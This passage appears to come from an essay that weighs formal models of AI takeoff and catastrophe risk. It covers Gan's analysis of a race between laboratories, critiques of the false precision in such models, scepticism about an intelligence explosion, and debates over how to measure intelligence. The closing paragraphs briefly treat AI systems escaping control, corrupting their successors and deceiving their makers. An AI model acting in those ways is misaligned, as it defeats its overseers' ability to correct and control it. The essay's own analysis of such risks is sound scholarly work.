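The *AI 2027* forecasters argue that people can't avoid making judgements about AI's future. This applies to danger too, since anyone who supports or opposes a pause already has some view about feedback, competition and safety research. But these views often rest on undefined terms. Cunningham and colleagues note that people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from a technology that contributes to its own improvement, which could describe almost every technology in history, to one that has fully automated the process. Two people can argue about it without noticing that they mean different things. Writing an equation forces them to choose a meaning and shows which measurement would bear on their disagreement.

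One example is Gan's analysis of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from going faster as it did before. That conclusion doesn't depend on the 75 percent figure. Someone who disagrees can name the assumption they reject. For example, they might argue that serious audits would take up staff and computing power that laboratories now use to go faster.

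Critics who see false precision in these models can cite the same paper. Gan reports that making every laboratory devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety would lower the risk from 75.0 to 53.6 percent. The starting figure is a judgement about an event that has never happened, though the decimal place makes it look like a measurement. Researchers can compare a model of speed with past progress, but they have no past AI catastrophes to calibrate a model of danger. Such numbers are also easy to repeat without their assumptions, as happened with *AI 2027* and as Pfleiderer's account of chameleon models would predict.

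Gan calls the numbers illustrative and repeats the main calculation with a 25 percent risk at full speed. With a 75 percent risk, competition for the prize explains 65 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over two ways of calculating it. With a 25 percent risk, it explains 44 percent. The share depends on a guess about the risk at full speed, but competition matters a good deal in both cases.

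This reply works for conclusions that hold when the model changes as well as its inputs, but several conclusions about danger do not. Disclosure raises the risk in one model and supports restraint in another, openness can slow a race or strengthen a feedback loop, and delay without safety learning can increase the risk. If the critics object only to the models' numerical precision, their objection is too narrow, because even the direction of an effect can depend on a model's rules.

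Another sceptic, El Louadi (2025), argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that the case for catastrophe depends on an intelligence explosion, superintelligence and lethal misalignment, and that nobody had observed any of them by November 2025. He adds that yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose almost fivefold. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100 percent, so gains must shrink as models approach that limit. He also claims that progress depends only on inputs humans control. METR's later estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, mostly because of AI, weakens that claim. The estimate isn't evidence of an explosion or lethal misalignment, though, and he is right that each step needs its own evidence.

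The AI researcher François Chollet objects to how people measure intelligence. In Ord's summary, Chollet sees intelligence as the ability to learn a wide variety of skills efficiently, so we should measure capability per unit of input, such as training data or computing power. If one system masters a game after ten hours of practice and another needs ten thousand, the first is far more intelligent, even if they end up equally capable. On this view, a company could raise capability enormously by adding data and chips without making its systems more intelligent.

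Takeoff modellers have a partial answer. They already measure capability per unit of computing power, as algorithmic efficiency, though usually on familiar tasks rather than new ones. They also don't need a complete measure of intelligence to describe the feedback loop. Burtsev calls his variable a measure of research capability, not of intelligence in general, and Cunningham and colleagues separate the abilities that improve algorithms from those the rest of the economy needs.

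The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", argue that AI's effect on society depends on how people and institutions adopt it, which usually takes much longer than inventing it. If so, a capability curve is a poor guide to the pace of change in hospitals, courts or armies, and slow adoption would give people time to find faults. Those who worry about takeoff can reply that some of the danger arises earlier, inside the company building the AI, where a system could corrupt its successors before other institutions adopt it.

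But that reply depends on particular abilities and tendencies, which a single number can hide. In Gan's model, one index represents an AI system's skill at research, its ability to escape control and its tendency to pursue goals its makers didn't intend. These traits could change separately. A system could become a superb researcher without becoming any more likely to deceive its makers, for example, so two systems with the same score could carry very different risks.
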